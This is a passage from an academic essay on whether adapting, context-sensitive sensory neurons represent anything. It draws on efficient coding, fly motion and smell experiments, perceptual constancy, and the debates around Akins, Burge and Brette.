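The bottom row shows that adaptation gives the sensor no extra capacity. The fixed sensor uses almost half of each reading to identify the setting, whereas the adapting sensor uses the whole reading to locate X within the setting. This is an improvement only if the consumer can get the setting from another source, in which case it has 4.91 bits about X, enough to place the intensity in one of thirty narrow bands. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that settings last much longer than readings.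 If the animal stays in the shade for a thousand readings, a fixed sensor sends the same 1.58 bits about the setting a thousand times. If the light changed unpredictably between readings, the sensor would have no stable setting to adapt to.

In this example no intensity occurs in more than one setting, so the adapting sensor never gives two responses to the same X. But real settings overlap, so an adapting sensor can be context-sensitive in the full sense, responding differently to the same X in different settings. If the sensor moved from a setting of 10 to 100 units to one of 30 to 300, its response to 45 units would drop from the seventh level to the second.

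Neuroscientists know the general version of this reasoning as efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons transmit as much information as their limits allow. Let p(s) be how often each input s occurs, and let f be an increasing mapping from inputs to outputs between 0 and a maximum M. If the noise is the same at every output, a reading carries the most information when all outputs occur equally often, so that each has probability density 1/M. Since equal slices of probability must correspond, p(s) ds = dr/M, and therefore

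f(s) = M ∫ p(s′) ds′,

where the integral runs over all inputs up to s. The best mapping is steepest where inputs are most common. It follows that when p(s) changes, so does the best f. Gutierrez and Denève credit Horace Barlow (1961) and Simon Laughlin (1981) with showing that neurons early in sensory processing do adjust their thresholds and their *gain*, which is how steeply the response grows with the input. Duong, Bredenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Coding Efficiency in Recurrent Cortical Circuits via Gain Control*, likewise cite experiments in which individual neurons changed their gain so as to maximise information transmission in different contexts.

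### The fly's motion neuron

Some of the best evidence comes from H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to motion across the visual field. Brenner, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2000), in *Adaptive Rescaling Maximizes Information Transmission*, start from the fact that eyes adapt to the average level of light, which keeps them sensitive to fluctuations around it. But natural signals also alternate between calm periods and periods of large fluctuation, so a sensor that adapted only to the average would leave most of its output range unused in the calm periods and reach the limits of that range in the others. They found that H1 also adjusts to the size of the fluctuations.

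*Multiple Timescales of Adaptation in a Neural Code* (Fairhall, Lewen and colleagues, 2000) examined how fast this happens by showing flies a rapidly varying motion whose statistics also changed over time. The team's fuller report in *Nature* the following year, *Efficiency and ambiguity in an adaptive neural code*, worked out the relation between velocity and firing at successive stages of the stimulus. The relation changed with the size of the fluctuations, but the curves roughly coincided once velocity s was divided by σ, the standard deviation of the velocities at the time. The neuron's momentary response therefore depends on s/σ. A velocity of 10 degrees per second when σ is 5 has about the same effect as 40 degrees per second when σ is 20.

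No system could make this adjustment instantly. A single large velocity might be a rare event in a calm period, so the system needs several samples to establish that the fluctuations have grown. Fairhall and colleagues found that H1 adapts on timescales consistent with the best possible estimate of the variance, but that its overall firing rate takes much longer to settle.

Because of the rescaling, a brief burst of spikes could indicate either a slow movement in a calm period or a fast one in a turbulent period. According to the 2001 paper, the rate and timing of the spikes over a longer stretch carry information about σ, which resolves the ambiguity. In terms of the ten-level sensor, the neuron also transmits the 1.58 bits about the setting, but slowly, in the same stream of spikes. This answers the worry that an adapted signal must lack its context. The cells receiving H1's spikes may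 not use the slow component, however, since the experiments show only that the information is available.

### The same light from different surfaces

The argument from perceptual constancy concerns properties of objects, such as *reflectance*, the fraction of incoming light that a surface sends back. Reflectance is useful to an animal because it stays the same when a cloud passes, but the eye receives only the reflected light, which is reflectance multiplied by illumination. Grey paper with a reflectance of 0.2 under 1,000 units of light sends 200 units to the eye, and so does white paper with a reflectance of 0.8 under 250 units. A rule whose only input is those 200 units can't give the right reflectance for both papers. A state that tracks reflectance must therefore respond differently to the same light, depending on the illumination or on some clue to it.

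One simple clue is the average light from the whole scene. Suppose that surfaces reflect 0.4 of the light on average. Under 1,000 units of illumination, the average light is 400, and the grey paper sends half of that. Under 250 units, the average is 100, and the white paper sends twice that. Multiplying these ratios by 0.4 gives the correct reflectances, 0.2 and 0.8. So a sensor that adapts to the average light to save its range also provides much of constancy. The method fails when the scene is unusual. In a snowfield where surfaces reflect 0.8 on average, white paper under 250 units sends the average amount of light, so the rule assigns it a reflectance of 0.4 instead of 0.8. The system clearly misrepresents the paper because it relied on a regularity that didn't hold.

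Someone who thinks that representation requires a stable mapping from reflectance to response can accept every step of the constancy argument. The response to the light reaching the eye is context sensitive, because 200 units have different effects in different illuminations. But in ordinary scenes the response to reflectance is invariant, because white paper has the same effect in sun and shade. The system uses context to remove context's influence on the final state. The ten-level sensor is different, because its response varies even when the quantity it is supposed to represent stays the same.

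### Burge on perception and registration

The philosopher Tyler Burge gives constancy a much larger role. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he distinguishes perception from sensory registration, in which a state responds to something, and may have the biological function of doing so, without representing anything. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote his claim that perceptual constancies are "necessary and sufficient for the system's being a perceptual system". They explain that for Burge a constancy mechanism produces one type of response to varying stimulation, and this response correlates with one type of thing in the environment. For example, someone walking around a square table sees one unchanging shape, although the image on the retina changes continually. Similarly, someone walking away from a loudspeaker hears the music at a constant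 volume.

Any one of those retinal images could have come from a table of a different shape. Burge holds that perceptual systems select one cause through what he calls formation principles, regular processes that favour some possible causes of the stimulation over others. These principles work because tables that keep changing shape are rare. The perceiver does not need to know or apply them, just as no one needs to know that the average reflectance is 0.4 in order to see.

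Burge does not offer a tracking account. He accepts that perceptual states have the function of indicating things, but he denies that fulfilling a function is the same as being accurate, since a quick and inaccurate sense can serve an animal better than a slow and accurate one. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he says that a perceptual state's job is "to get something right, not to get something done". He thinks that explanations in terms of information or function are not specific enough to replace perceptual psychologists' explanations, which mention accuracy directly.

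On Burge's view, adaptation alone would not be enough for perception. The ten-level sensor adapts, but it doesn't recover any constant property, and its consumer has to supply the setting, so by his standard it merely registers light. A system that recovers reflectance by dividing the light by the scene's average is a much better candidate.

Adams and Maher doubt that this difference is enough to make a constancy mechanism represent if a simple sensor does not. Both produce their responses automatically, through law-like processes. The constancy mechanism's response correlates with something further away, and over more varied conditions, but Adams and Maher argue that if the simple sensor's correlation does not make it a representation, a more elaborate correlation won't either. They add that a constancy mechanism taken by itself represents only derivatively, so understanding how it works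 cannot fully explain what makes anything represent in its own right. This is a good objection to the claim that constancy is *sufficient* for perception. It is less damaging to the constancy argument, which needs only the weaker claim that a system cannot track reflectance across illuminations without taking illumination into account. That claim follows from the multiplication of reflectance and illumination, and doesn't depend on where perception begins.

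### Readouts that do and do not follow adaptation

If a sensor's mapping shifts and its consumer's does not, the consumer should make systematic errors. People do make such errors, as when they watch a waterfall for a while and the rocks beside it then appear to move upwards. Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli (2009), in *Is the Homunculus "Aware" of Sensory Adaptation?*, used simulations to test whether a consumer that fails to adjust would explain the errors people make about motion and contrast.

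They modelled perception in two stages. A population of neurons responds noisily to a stimulus, and a decoder turns the responses into an estimate. The "aware" decoder always uses the neurons' current mapping from stimuli to responses, while the "unaware" decoder keeps using the mapping from before adaptation. Neither is aware in the ordinary sense. The aware decoder need not receive a separate signal about the state of adaptation, because the population's own responses might carry that information.

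The motion simulation used 100 neurons whose preferred directions were spread evenly around the circle. Adaptation to motion at 0 degrees reduced each neuron's gain according to how close its preferred direction was to 0. When the test stimulus then moved at 30 degrees, neurons preferring directions near 0 responded much less than before, while the responses of those preferring 60 hardly changed. The peak of activity across the population therefore moved away from 0. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the aware decoder corrected for this shift and showed no bias. The unaware decoder estimated directions too far from 0, as human observers do for differences of up to about 90 degrees. People who have adapted to a high-contrast pattern also see later patterns as fainter than they are, and in simulations of contrast only the unaware decoder made this error.

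So a fixed consumer fits the human data better, at least for these two illusions. Seriès and colleagues say they cannot uniquely identify the source of the bias, and their basic model missed some details, including a slight reversal of the effect for very different directions. But if they are broadly right, the neurons' responses still contain the information needed for a correct estimate, and the error comes from how the rest of the system reads them. That would be an instance of what Baker and colleagues call misuse.

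An observer who is wrong about absolute values may still be good at telling two values apart, which is what the argument from limited range is concerned with. Seriès and colleagues derive this separation formally. Let σ̂ be the standard deviation of a decoder's estimates (not the σ of the fly experiments) and b′ the rate at which its bias changes with the stimulus. The smallest difference that the observer can reliably detect is

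δ = D σ̂ / (1 + b′),

where D depends on how often the observer has to be right. The denominator appears because a growing bias pushes neighbouring estimates apart and so makes them easier to distinguish. A standard result in statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound, implies that σ̂ is at least (1 + b′)/√I, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the responses change with the stimulus relative to their noise. Substituting this into the formula gives

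δ ≥ D / √I.

Because the bias has dropped out, how finely an observer could discriminate depends only on the neurons, even when the decoder gets every absolute value wrong. A consumer that never learns the setting could therefore still benefit from adaptation if it only has to compare things within that setting.

The measured gains in people are modest, however. After adaptation to a direction of motion, one experiment cited by Seriès and colleagues found slightly better discrimination near that direction, and another found no change. For directions further away, discrimination became substantially worse. After adaptation to high contrast, discrimination improved a little at high contrasts and worsened at low ones. This is roughly what a sensor that moves its few outputs to a new range should produce, but the benefits are less consistent than the argument from limited range suggests.

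### When a fixed readout is enough

Gutierrez and Denève use a model to show that neurons can adapt individually without causing errors in a fixed consumer. They presented a sequence of digits, each for 200 milliseconds, to a simulated network of 400 neurons and trained a decoder to reconstruct the digits from the spikes. The decoder succeeded in a randomly connected network without adaptation. When each neuron's past spikes reduced its later activity for about two seconds, the reconstructions became highly inaccurate, because the response to one digit now depended on the digits before it.

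They then derived the network's connections from a single goal, which was to minimise

(φ − φ̂)² + μ Σ fᵢ².

Here φ is the stimulus, φ̂ is the decoder's estimate, fᵢ is the recent activity of neuron i, and μ sets the size of the penalty on activity. The estimate is a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, φ̂ = Σ wᵢrᵢ, with fixed weights. The penalty makes busy neurons fire less, and the error term makes others compensate. The neurons coordinate this by inhibiting one another.

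With two neurons whose weights are 1 and 2, a stimulus of 10 might first produce responses of 10 and 0, and later responses of 4 and 3. Both pairs give an estimate of 10, since 10 + 2 × 0 = 10 and 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Someone recording from either neuron would conclude that its mapping had shifted, but the consumer can ignore the shift because the weighted sum stays the same. In a simulation with ten neurons, however, the estimate became more biased and more variable as less precise neurons took over. The simulation was derived from an assumed goal, so it shows that such coordination is possible but not how common it is in brains.

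The model also provides a reason for adaptation unrelated to range, which is saving energy. Its neurons adapt while the population's mapping stays fixed, so the population doesn't discriminate any better in any particular setting. Evidence that single neurons adapt is therefore weaker support for the argument from limited range than it first appears. One also has to check whether the mapping shifts at the level the consumer uses.

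### Several fixed sensors, and a fly that undoes its adaptation

Premise 4 of the argument concerns a single sensor. Three fixed ten-level sensors could each cover one setting, and together they would distinguish thirty bands of intensity without adapting. The consumer would not need separate information about the setting, because it could identify the setting by which sensor was in its working range. This design requires three times as many sensors, two of which would be of no use at any given moment. The argument from limited range therefore shows that adaptation is necessary only where a system cannot have more sensors.

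The sense of smell uses something close to this alternative. Brandão, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Undoing of firing rate adaptation enables invariant population codes*, note that an animal has many types of smell receptor, which differ in their sensitivity to the same odour. As the concentration rises, the more sensitive receptors reach their maximum and less sensitive ones begin to respond, so the system is rarely out of range. The fly's smell neurons still adapt. When an odour persists, they fire less, both to that odour and to further odours. We would expect little adaptation here if limited range were the only reason to adapt.

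The next stage of the circuit largely cancels this change. Martelli and Fiala (2019), in *Slow presynaptic mechanisms that mediate adaptation in the olfactory pathway of Drosophila*, had found that calcium signals at the ends of these neurons, where they pass messages to other cells, do not follow the adaptation in firing rate. Brandão and colleagues tested this by making one type of smell neuron respond to light, which let them control its background and test stimulation precisely. When the test was stronger than the background, the size of the calcium signal did not depend on the background, even though the firing rate had adapted. When the test was weaker than the background, the signal fell below its usual level.

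The calcium signal became dependent on the background when the researchers blocked either the neurons' output or the receptors for GABA, the chemical that inhibitory neurons release. The circuit therefore seems to restore the signal through inhibitory feedback. But one of the regions tested kept its invariance when the researchers blocked the receptors, so this was not the mechanism everywhere.

Their model explains what kind of adaptation the circuit can undo. Let F(s) be the firing rate that an odour of strength s produces without a background, and F_B(s) the rate that it produces against a background of strength s_B. The calcium signal under adaptation is proportional to the sustained effect of the background plus the adapted response, F(s_B) + F_B(s). For this to equal the unadapted value F(s), we need

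F_B(s) = F(s) − F(s_B).

Suppose the background alone would produce 40 spikes per second and the test odour alone 100. The adapted neuron must respond to the test with 60, and the sustained 40 brings the total back to 100. The neuron therefore has to subtract a fixed amount from its response. Under efficient coding for a single neuron, it should instead shift its range of sensitivity towards the background. Recordings from smell neurons fit a reduction in response better than a shift in sensitivity.

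Brandão and colleagues found the same one-sided invariance in the next cells along the pathway, although an earlier study had reported that these cells' firing adapts. They suggest that the results might differ because they controlled the odours more finely, or because calcium and firing might behave differently. To check the second possibility, they measured the cells' voltage and again found that a background did not weaken the response to an increase.

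### Absolute values or contrast?

One can accept all the experimental results and still resist the argument from limited range. If H1's momentary response depends on s/σ, perhaps it represents relative velocity rather than velocity. The ten-level sensor might likewise represent how bright something is relative to the current setting. On this description, neither mapping shifts, because the same relative value always produces the same response.

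Relative values are sometimes more useful than absolute ones. White paper reflects four times as much light as grey paper beside it, whether both lie in the sun (800 units against 200) or in the shade (200 against 50). This contrast is a better guide to the edge of an object than either intensity, but it is useless to an animal deciding whether it is dark enough to come out and feed. So the redescription is reasonable where the consumer needs only relative values. But where the consumer combines the response with information about the setting to recover the absolute value, the redescription leaves out what the response contributes to the animal's success.

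A population of neurons can serve both kinds of consumer. Brandão and colleagues simulated many smell neurons with different sensitivities and compared ways the neurons could adapt. When each neuron shifted its sensitivity, the pattern of activity across the population still indicated the odour's strength, but the same contrast with the background could produce very different patterns. When each neuron instead reduced the size of its response, the patterns varied along two dimensions, and both strength and contrast could be read from them. The researchers suggest that the fly needs both, because it has to recognise an odour against any background to recall what it has learned about it, and it starts searching when the concentration drops.

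## The argument that context-sensitive states represent nothing

Adaptation lets a sensor make better use of its few outputs, but it also makes the response ambiguous to any system without information about how the sensor has adapted. Two critics base arguments on this ambiguity. The philosopher Kathleen Akins (1996), in *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States*, uses the temperature receptors in human skin to suggest that many sensory signals may not be about anything. The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, examines how researchers establish what a neuron "encodes" and concludes that neural codes represent much less than his colleagues suppose.

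### Receptors that make poor thermometers

Akins attacks what she calls the traditional view of the senses. On this view, the brain has access to the world only through sensory signals, so those signals must be faithful. The philosopher William Bechtel's UC San Diego lecture slides, *What is Represented in the Brain?*, give three requirements for faithfulness. Each signal must correlate reliably with a particular feature of the world. Relations between features, such as one temperature being higher than another, must be preserved as relations between signals. The senses must also be "servile", adding no interpretation of their own. The traditional view allows for some errors, but not widespread ones.

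A thermometer meets these conditions, but Akins argues that our skin does not. Warm and cold receptors have a static response, the firing rate they settle at when the temperature is constant, and a dynamic response to changes in temperature. When the skin warms, a warm receptor's firing rate jumps and then falls to a new steady level, and when the skin cools, the rate drops sharply and then rises to a new steady level. Cold receptors do the reverse, and in both types a larger temperature change produces a larger jump.

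Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warm receptor settles at 25 spikes per second when the skin is at 32°C. It might briefly fire at 50 if the skin has just warmed to 32°C from 30°C, and at 5 if the skin has just cooled to 32°C from 34°C. The response is context sensitive because it depends on the context, here the previous temperature, even though the current temperature is the same.

Some ambiguity would remain even after the rate settled. As temperature increases, the static response rises to a peak and then falls, so the same settled rate can correspond to two temperatures. The mixture of receptors also varies across the body. Parchment (2016), in *Closing the Representational Gap*, an undergraduate essay that summarises Akins's case in detail, reports that the nose has eight cold receptors for every warm one and that the lips have almost only cold receptors. Because of this variation,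 someone wading into a cold lake feels the same water as much colder at the belly than at the feet.

Her best-known illustration is a demonstration associated with John Locke. A person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm water. The water feels warmer to the hand that was in the cold, whereas two thermometers moved in the same way would soon show the same temperature.

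Akins calls sensory systems like this one *narcissistic*, a metaphor for responses that depend on what a stimulus means for the body as well as on the stimulus itself. In Parchment's paraphrase, the signal from a cold head is less like "it is this cold up here" than "it is too cold up here". Akins doesn't consider this a defect. She writes that the system is "not merely inept, a defective indicator of surface temperature", because it warns of damage to the skin and of changes that are likely to matter. With an accurate thermometer in the skin, the nervous system would still have to work out whether a given temperature called for action. Slides from UC San Diego offer the comparison of a bacterium following a chemical gradient, which needs to register whether the concentration is rising but not what it is.

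### From "not a thermometer" to "not about anything"

So far, the argument supports only the conclusion that these receptors do not represent temperature. They might still represent something else, such as how fast the skin is warming. Akins's other example, the muscle spindle, is meant to cast doubt on this possibility too. Spindles are stretch sensors inside muscles. As a muscle extends or contracts, feedback from the nervous system alters how the spindle responds to changes in length.

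In a simplified version, a spindle fires at a rate

r = k(L − 8),

where L is the muscle's length in centimetres and k is a sensitivity that the nervous system controls. When k is 10, a length of 10 cm produces 20 spikes per second. When k is 5, it takes 12 cm to produce the same 20. The spindle is therefore not a fixed detector of length. It isn't a fixed detector of changes in length either, since a stretch of 1 cm adds 10 spikes per second in the first case and 5 in the second.

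One can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. The responses of narcissistic sensors do not go in a fixed way with any external property.
2. Because internal processes keep retuning sensors, many responses do not go in a fixed way with any property relative to the organism either.
3. A sensory response is about a property only if it goes with that property in a fixed way.
4. So many sensory responses are not about anything.

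The first two premises are about sensors, and the evidence for them is good, at least for Akins's examples. The third is about representation, and the argument needs it to get from "not a thermometer" to "not about anything". It is the fixed-mapping reading of "reliably, in normal conditions", which none of the main tracking theories explicitly adopts. The traditional view, as Akins describes it, does seem to include this reading, so her argument is stronger against that view than against tracking accounts in general.

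Akins is also less consistent about the conclusion than this reconstruction suggests. UC San Diego's slides quote her describing sensory systems as "nonrepresentational", but also saying that vision requires "diverse representational schemes". Bechtel thinks that her real concern is with beliefs. We believe, for example, that it is over 70°F outside, or that the cup on the table is the one we saw yesterday. Akins doubts that we can explain how such thoughts come to be about the world by pointing to receptors whose job is to guide movement. A natural reply is that the brain extracts the temperature from the receptors' signals. She answers that this expresses faith in the traditional view, because there is little evidence that every sensory system can decode its own responses. Her demand for evidence is fair, but it doesn't support premise 3.

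### What the receptors do for the body

Crawford Elder's 1998 reply draws on Millikan's theory. Akins complains that traditionalists ask what a sensory system detects when they ought to ask what it does. Elder points out that Millikan, who fits Akins's description of a traditionalist, already gives priority to what the system does. She brings in features of the environment only as conditions that must hold for the system to steer behaviour successfully.

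This gives a sensible account of the two hands. Suppose a burst from the cold receptors helps trigger movements or changes in blood flow that protect the skin from rapid cooling. Those responses are useful when the skin is cooling rapidly, so the burst represents rapid cooling. In the lukewarm water, the hand from the hot basin is cooling and the hand from the cold basin is warming, so both hands' signals are correct. The mistake comes later, if the person concludes that the water is warmer around one hand than around the other.

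Elder rejects premise 3. On his view, a response can be about a condition because a consumer depends on it, even if the mapping shifts, provided that the steering still works. He also claims that gearing behaviour to features of the environment is the only strategy simple enough for natural selection to find and reliable enough for it to keep. This is plausible as a generalisation, but it would need checking for each sense. Elder expects the details for temperature to differ from those for vision and smell, which concern things at a distance. With temperature, the relevant condition may be partly in the skin itself, but a signal about one's own skin is still about something.

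Bechtel concedes more in his reply. He is willing to call the receptors narcissistic, and suggests that they represent narcissistic contents such as "too hot" and "too cold". He also asks what is wrong with a context-sensitive detector, one whose sensitivity depends on other activity in the system. He requires only that whatever uses the detector's response also be sensitive to how the system has calibrated it. In the spindle example, a consumer that receives both r and k can recover the length, since L = r/k + 8. The nervous system sets k, so other circuits could in principle receive a copy of it, though whether they use one is an empirical question.

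A more ambitious reply is that we represent temperature after all. Van Westen (2023), in *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception*, argues that philosophers often assume too much about representation, in particular that a representation must occur reliably with its object or closely resemble it. Van Westen thinks that content depends on how a system uses the information it carries, and distinguishes representations of the body's core temperature, of skin temperature at a location, and of the temperature of external objects. On a competing view, which van Westen rejects, we perceive the rate at which heat flows between the body and its surroundings. This view also implies that the receptors represent something, and it would explain why a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one on the same day.

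### The Watt governor as a test

If being "too hot" for the organism is enough to give a state its content, many simple devices might have contents. Bechtel himself discusses the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical shaft with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine and lets the arms sink again.

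At a steady speed, and ignoring the drag of the linkage, the angle θ between each arm and the shaft satisfies

cos θ = g/(lω²),

where g is the strength of gravity, l the length of the arm and ω the speed of rotation. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 revolutions per minute, 60° at 60 and 69° at 70.

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as a model of cognition without computation in the usual sense. Its arms, valve and engine continuously influence one another, and no part calculates the difference between the actual speed and a target and then issues a correction. Bechtel thinks that the arms measure the engine's speed, that the valve's response makes this measurement part of a control system, and that this is enough for representation. One might say that the arms represent the flywheel as turning too fast or too slowly, rather than at a particular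 speed.

But the arms' position alone does not determine this relative content. Suppose an engineer adjusts the linkage so that the engine settles at 50 revolutions per minute instead of 60. An arm angle of 50°, which corresponds to about 53 revolutions per minute, used to open the valve further and now narrows it. On Bechtel's suggestion, that angle used to represent "too slow" and now represents "too fast", even though the rule connecting speed and angle hasn't changed. So the governor is almost the reverse of a skin receptor, because its state maps to the absolute quantity in a fixed way while its relative content varies with how the consumer uses it. Bechtel can accept this, because he holds that content depends both on what a state measures and on how the measurement is used in control.

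His account also allows for some misrepresentation. If the belt driving the governor's shaft slips, the arms will sink and the valve will open even though the engine is already racing. Saying that the arms misrepresent the speed helps explain why the system fails. But we could also explain the failure mechanically, without mentioning representation, as Ramsey does with the firing pin. Anyone who agrees with Rupert that a representation must belong to a system capable of intelligent behaviour will think Bechtel's criterion is too broad.

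That may be right, but it does not help Akins. The governor's arms have a mapping about as fixed as any sensor's could be, so if they represent nothing, context sensitivity isn't the reason. Similarly, a stricter criterion that ruled out the skin's receptors because they merely trigger reflexes would also rule out an accurate thermometer wired to the same reflexes. Elder and Bechtel therefore have the stronger argument on premise 3. But neither explains how people come to have beliefs about temperature, so that part of Akins's challenge remains.

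### Brette on codes and the conditions of an experiment

Brette instead questions the inference from an experimental correlation to a claim about what a neuron encodes. Suppose researchers show an animal a bar at various angles, find that a neuron in V1 fires most when the bar is vertical, and conclude that the neuron encodes orientation. Brette objects to this conclusion in three steps.

1. The relation between firing and orientation holds only under the conditions of the experiment, which might include a single bar, a particular contrast and a particular task.
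2. The neuron's spike count does not carry those conditions, so the count alone does not determine an orientation.
3. Treating the conditions as further things that the neuron encodes does not solve the problem, because they help to define the property. Only some scenes contain a bar that has an orientation.

A made-up example shows how the steps build on one another. Three neurons prefer bars at 90° (vertical), 30° and 60°. At full contrast, each fires at 40 spikes per second for its preferred angle, 20 for a bar 30° away and 10 for a bar 60° away. Halving the contrast halves the response. When two bars cross, each neuron fires at the average of its rates for each bar alone.

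| Scene | Neuron preferring 90° | Neuron preferring 30° | Neuron preferring 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vertical bar, full contrast | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| One vertical bar, half contrast | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| One bar at 60°, full contrast | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Bars at 90° and 30°, 80% contrast | 20 | 20 | 16 |

The first neuron fires at 20 in three of these scenes, so its rate alone cannot distinguish a faint vertical bar from a strong tilted one. The two neurons' rates together can, because for a single bar their ratio depends only on the angle. It is 4 to 1 for a vertical bar at either contrast. So far, contrast looks like another variable that a larger code could include.

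In the last row, however, the first two neurons respond exactly as they do to a single bar at 60°. Someone who had experimented only with single bars would decode the crossed bars as one bar at an angle where there is no bar. We can't correct this by adding the orientation's context as another number, because this scene has no single orientation. Let F(I) be a neuron's response to an image I, and let B be the set of images that contain exactly one bar. "The neuron encodes orientation" means that F(I) varies with the orientation of the bar when I belongs to B. But the experimenter chose B, and in ordinary life the neuron also receives images outside it.

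In *Neural coding*, his response to his critics, Brette (2019) compares the neuron to a bureaucrat who has to fill in a form headed "orientation". She has no clear answer to write when there is no oriented bar in front of her. A bureaucrat with a form for the location of a sound has the same difficulty when there are two sounds, or only the wind.

This is a good argument against the idea that one neuron's spike count has the same meaning in every scene, but it is much less persuasive against representation in general. The third neuron in the table fires at 40 for the single tilted bar and at 16 for the crossed bars, so the three responses together separate all four scenes. Three neurons would fail to separate some other scenes, but an animal's visual system has far more than three, and it only has to handle the scenes the animal tends to encounter. When it fails, as in an illusion, we can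 say that it has misrepresented the scene. Similarly, if someone takes a fuel gauge out of a car and puts it on a shelf, there is no longer a fuel level for its needle to indicate, but this doesn't mean that the needle represented nothing in the car.

### Who supplies the missing conditions?

Of the 27 commentaries on the article that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published, Charles Gallistel's *Our understanding of neural codes rests on Shannon's foundations* (2019) bears most directly on step 2. It starts from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a signal carries information only relative to a set of possible messages. Gallistel holds that the structure of the brain determines this set, and that many of the messages are about quantities such as distances, directions and durations.

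If he is right, the conditions that give a spike count its meaning can be built into the receiver, so the count does not have to encode them. A cell that gets input from all three neurons in the table could respond only when the middle neuron fires much more than the other two. Its connections would then restrict its responses to single bars near 60°, even though no signal indicates that there is only one bar.

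Gallistel's example is an animal that uses the sun to fly in a constant direction. If its goal lies at a compass bearing of 120° and the sun is at 150°, the animal must keep the sun 30° to its right. When the sun has moved to 180°, the animal must keep it 60° to its right. Gallistel infers that the animal's brain subtracts one angle from the other, and therefore encodes the angles. Brette replies that the behavioural evidence shows only that the animal acts *as if* it had done the subtraction. He is right that this evidence doesn't show which neurons, if any, have a rate proportional to the sun's bearing. But unless landmarks or other cues are guiding the animal, something inside it must differ between the two times of day in a way that affects how it steers. That difference is enough for the receiver to take context into account, whether or not the receiver does arithmetic.

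Other commentators, whose views Brette summarises, tried to improve the notion of a code. Lehky and Sereno proposed replacing single neurons with large populations and looking at the relations between the populations' responses to different stimuli. Brette answers that populations are no different in principle, because an observer notices the relations, while the responses merely stand in them without representing them. This answer is reasonable if the relations merely exist, but it no longer works if a later process depends on them, because they then make a difference to the animal as well as to the observer.

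De-Wit and colleagues agreed with Brette that neuroscientists focus too much on what an experimenter can decode, and said the important question is what the brain can decode. Brette thinks that describing the brain as decoding is still a metaphor, because a real decoder turns a signal back into the original message, whereas the brain only produces more brain activity. He also argues that a reader inside the brain would already need to know what the code stands for. These objections work against a consumer that reads a message as a person does, but not against consumers in Shea's sense, which only have to react in a way that suits the condition represented.

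Brette's strongest case against pure correlation involves the heart. Schultz and Gava defined a neural code broadly, as the rules that map events in the world onto neural activity. The heart's electrically active cells fire faster when an animal runs faster, yet Schultz and Gava would not say that they encode running speed. Brette points out that their definition doesn't explain why not. An account based on function can explain it, because the cells drive the heartbeat and no consumer uses their firing as a guide to running speed.

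The same distinction applies to a mistake in hearing research that Brette blames on talk of codes. For decades, scientists believed that neurons in the lateral superior olive, a region of the brainstem, encoded the difference in loudness between the two ears. In 2018, Franken and colleagues found that researchers had been recording from local cells instead of the region's principal neurons, which fire only briefly and pass signals on to other areas. A good correlation had led researchers to the wrong vehicle. They corrected the mistake by asking which cells send signals to other parts of the brain, which is a question about consumers.

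### Must the organism know how the code has changed?

Brette also addresses the claim that adaptation increases the information a neuron transmits, which he says is true only for someone who knows how the neuron's mapping has changed. An experimenter knows this, but the rest of the animal's brain receives only the spikes. Anyone who thinks the animal benefits must show that it compensates precisely for the changes, and explain how it could do so without separate access to the stimulus.

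The request for evidence is fair, and the answer seems to differ between human motion perception and the fly's sense of smell. But a consumer that only compares stimuli within one setting does not need to compensate precisely for context. Consumers also do not always need separate access to the stimulus, as the fly's motion neuron shows.

Responses in V1 change with the animal's task as well as with adaptation. Charles Gilbert and Wu Li proposed in 2013 that higher areas of the brain instruct V1 to carry out a particular calculation, and so can interpret what comes back as the result of that calculation. Brette asks what would happen if several higher areas sent conflicting instructions, and how those areas coordinate with one another. The proposal needs answers to these questions, but they don't show that it is incoherent.

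### Breaking a system into parts

Barack and Jaegle's *Codes, Functions, and Causes* (2019) responds to another part of Brette's case, his claim that codes impose a one-way chain of causes on a brain full of loops. They argue that he mischaracterises the causal claims scientists make when they explain a system by breaking it into parts, and that such analyses are coherent and essential for building models of the brain. Each pair of parts can be related one way, as encoder and decoder, even if the system as a whole is circular.

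Brette answers with an example of three gears, each of which meshes with the other two. Any pair would turn, but the three together are stuck. He concludes that we have to study the organisation of a system, not just pairs of its components.

The conclusion is correct, but the example seems to favour Barack and Jaegle. Gears that mesh turn in opposite directions. If the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise, and the third would have to turn clockwise because it meshes with the second and anticlockwise because it meshes with the first. The rule for pairs, together with the arrangement, explains why the gears jam. Someone who studied only one pair would miss this, but analysing a system into parts doesn't require stopping there. Their reply does little to answer the argument about context, though, because a one-way link between two neurons may be a legitimate part of an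 explanation without telling us what either neuron represents.

### What Brette does not deny

Brette objects to identifying representations with encodings, though he says he does not reject representations themselves. His notion of encoding is demanding. He says an engineer's sensor makes a measurement when its output is in "reliable, invariant correspondence" with some physical quantity, and he equates this with an encoding. Since many sensory neurons adapt, and their spikes vary even when the stimulus is constant, he concludes that they are merely coupled to things and do not measure them. This invariance requirement is premise 3 of Akins's argument, but Brette makes it part of the definition of a code rather than a condition on representation.

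Brette's example of coupling is the stretch reflex, which uses muscle spindles, the sensors Akins discusses. When a muscle stretches, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. Brette says we can understand this just by showing that the muscle and the neurons together settle at a stable length, without finding a code for stretch or a subtraction in the motor neuron. He may be right about the reflex, which is close to Ramsey's idea of a relay. But the same kind of explanation would work if the spindle had a fixed mapping, so once again context sensitivity isn't what makes representation unnecessary.

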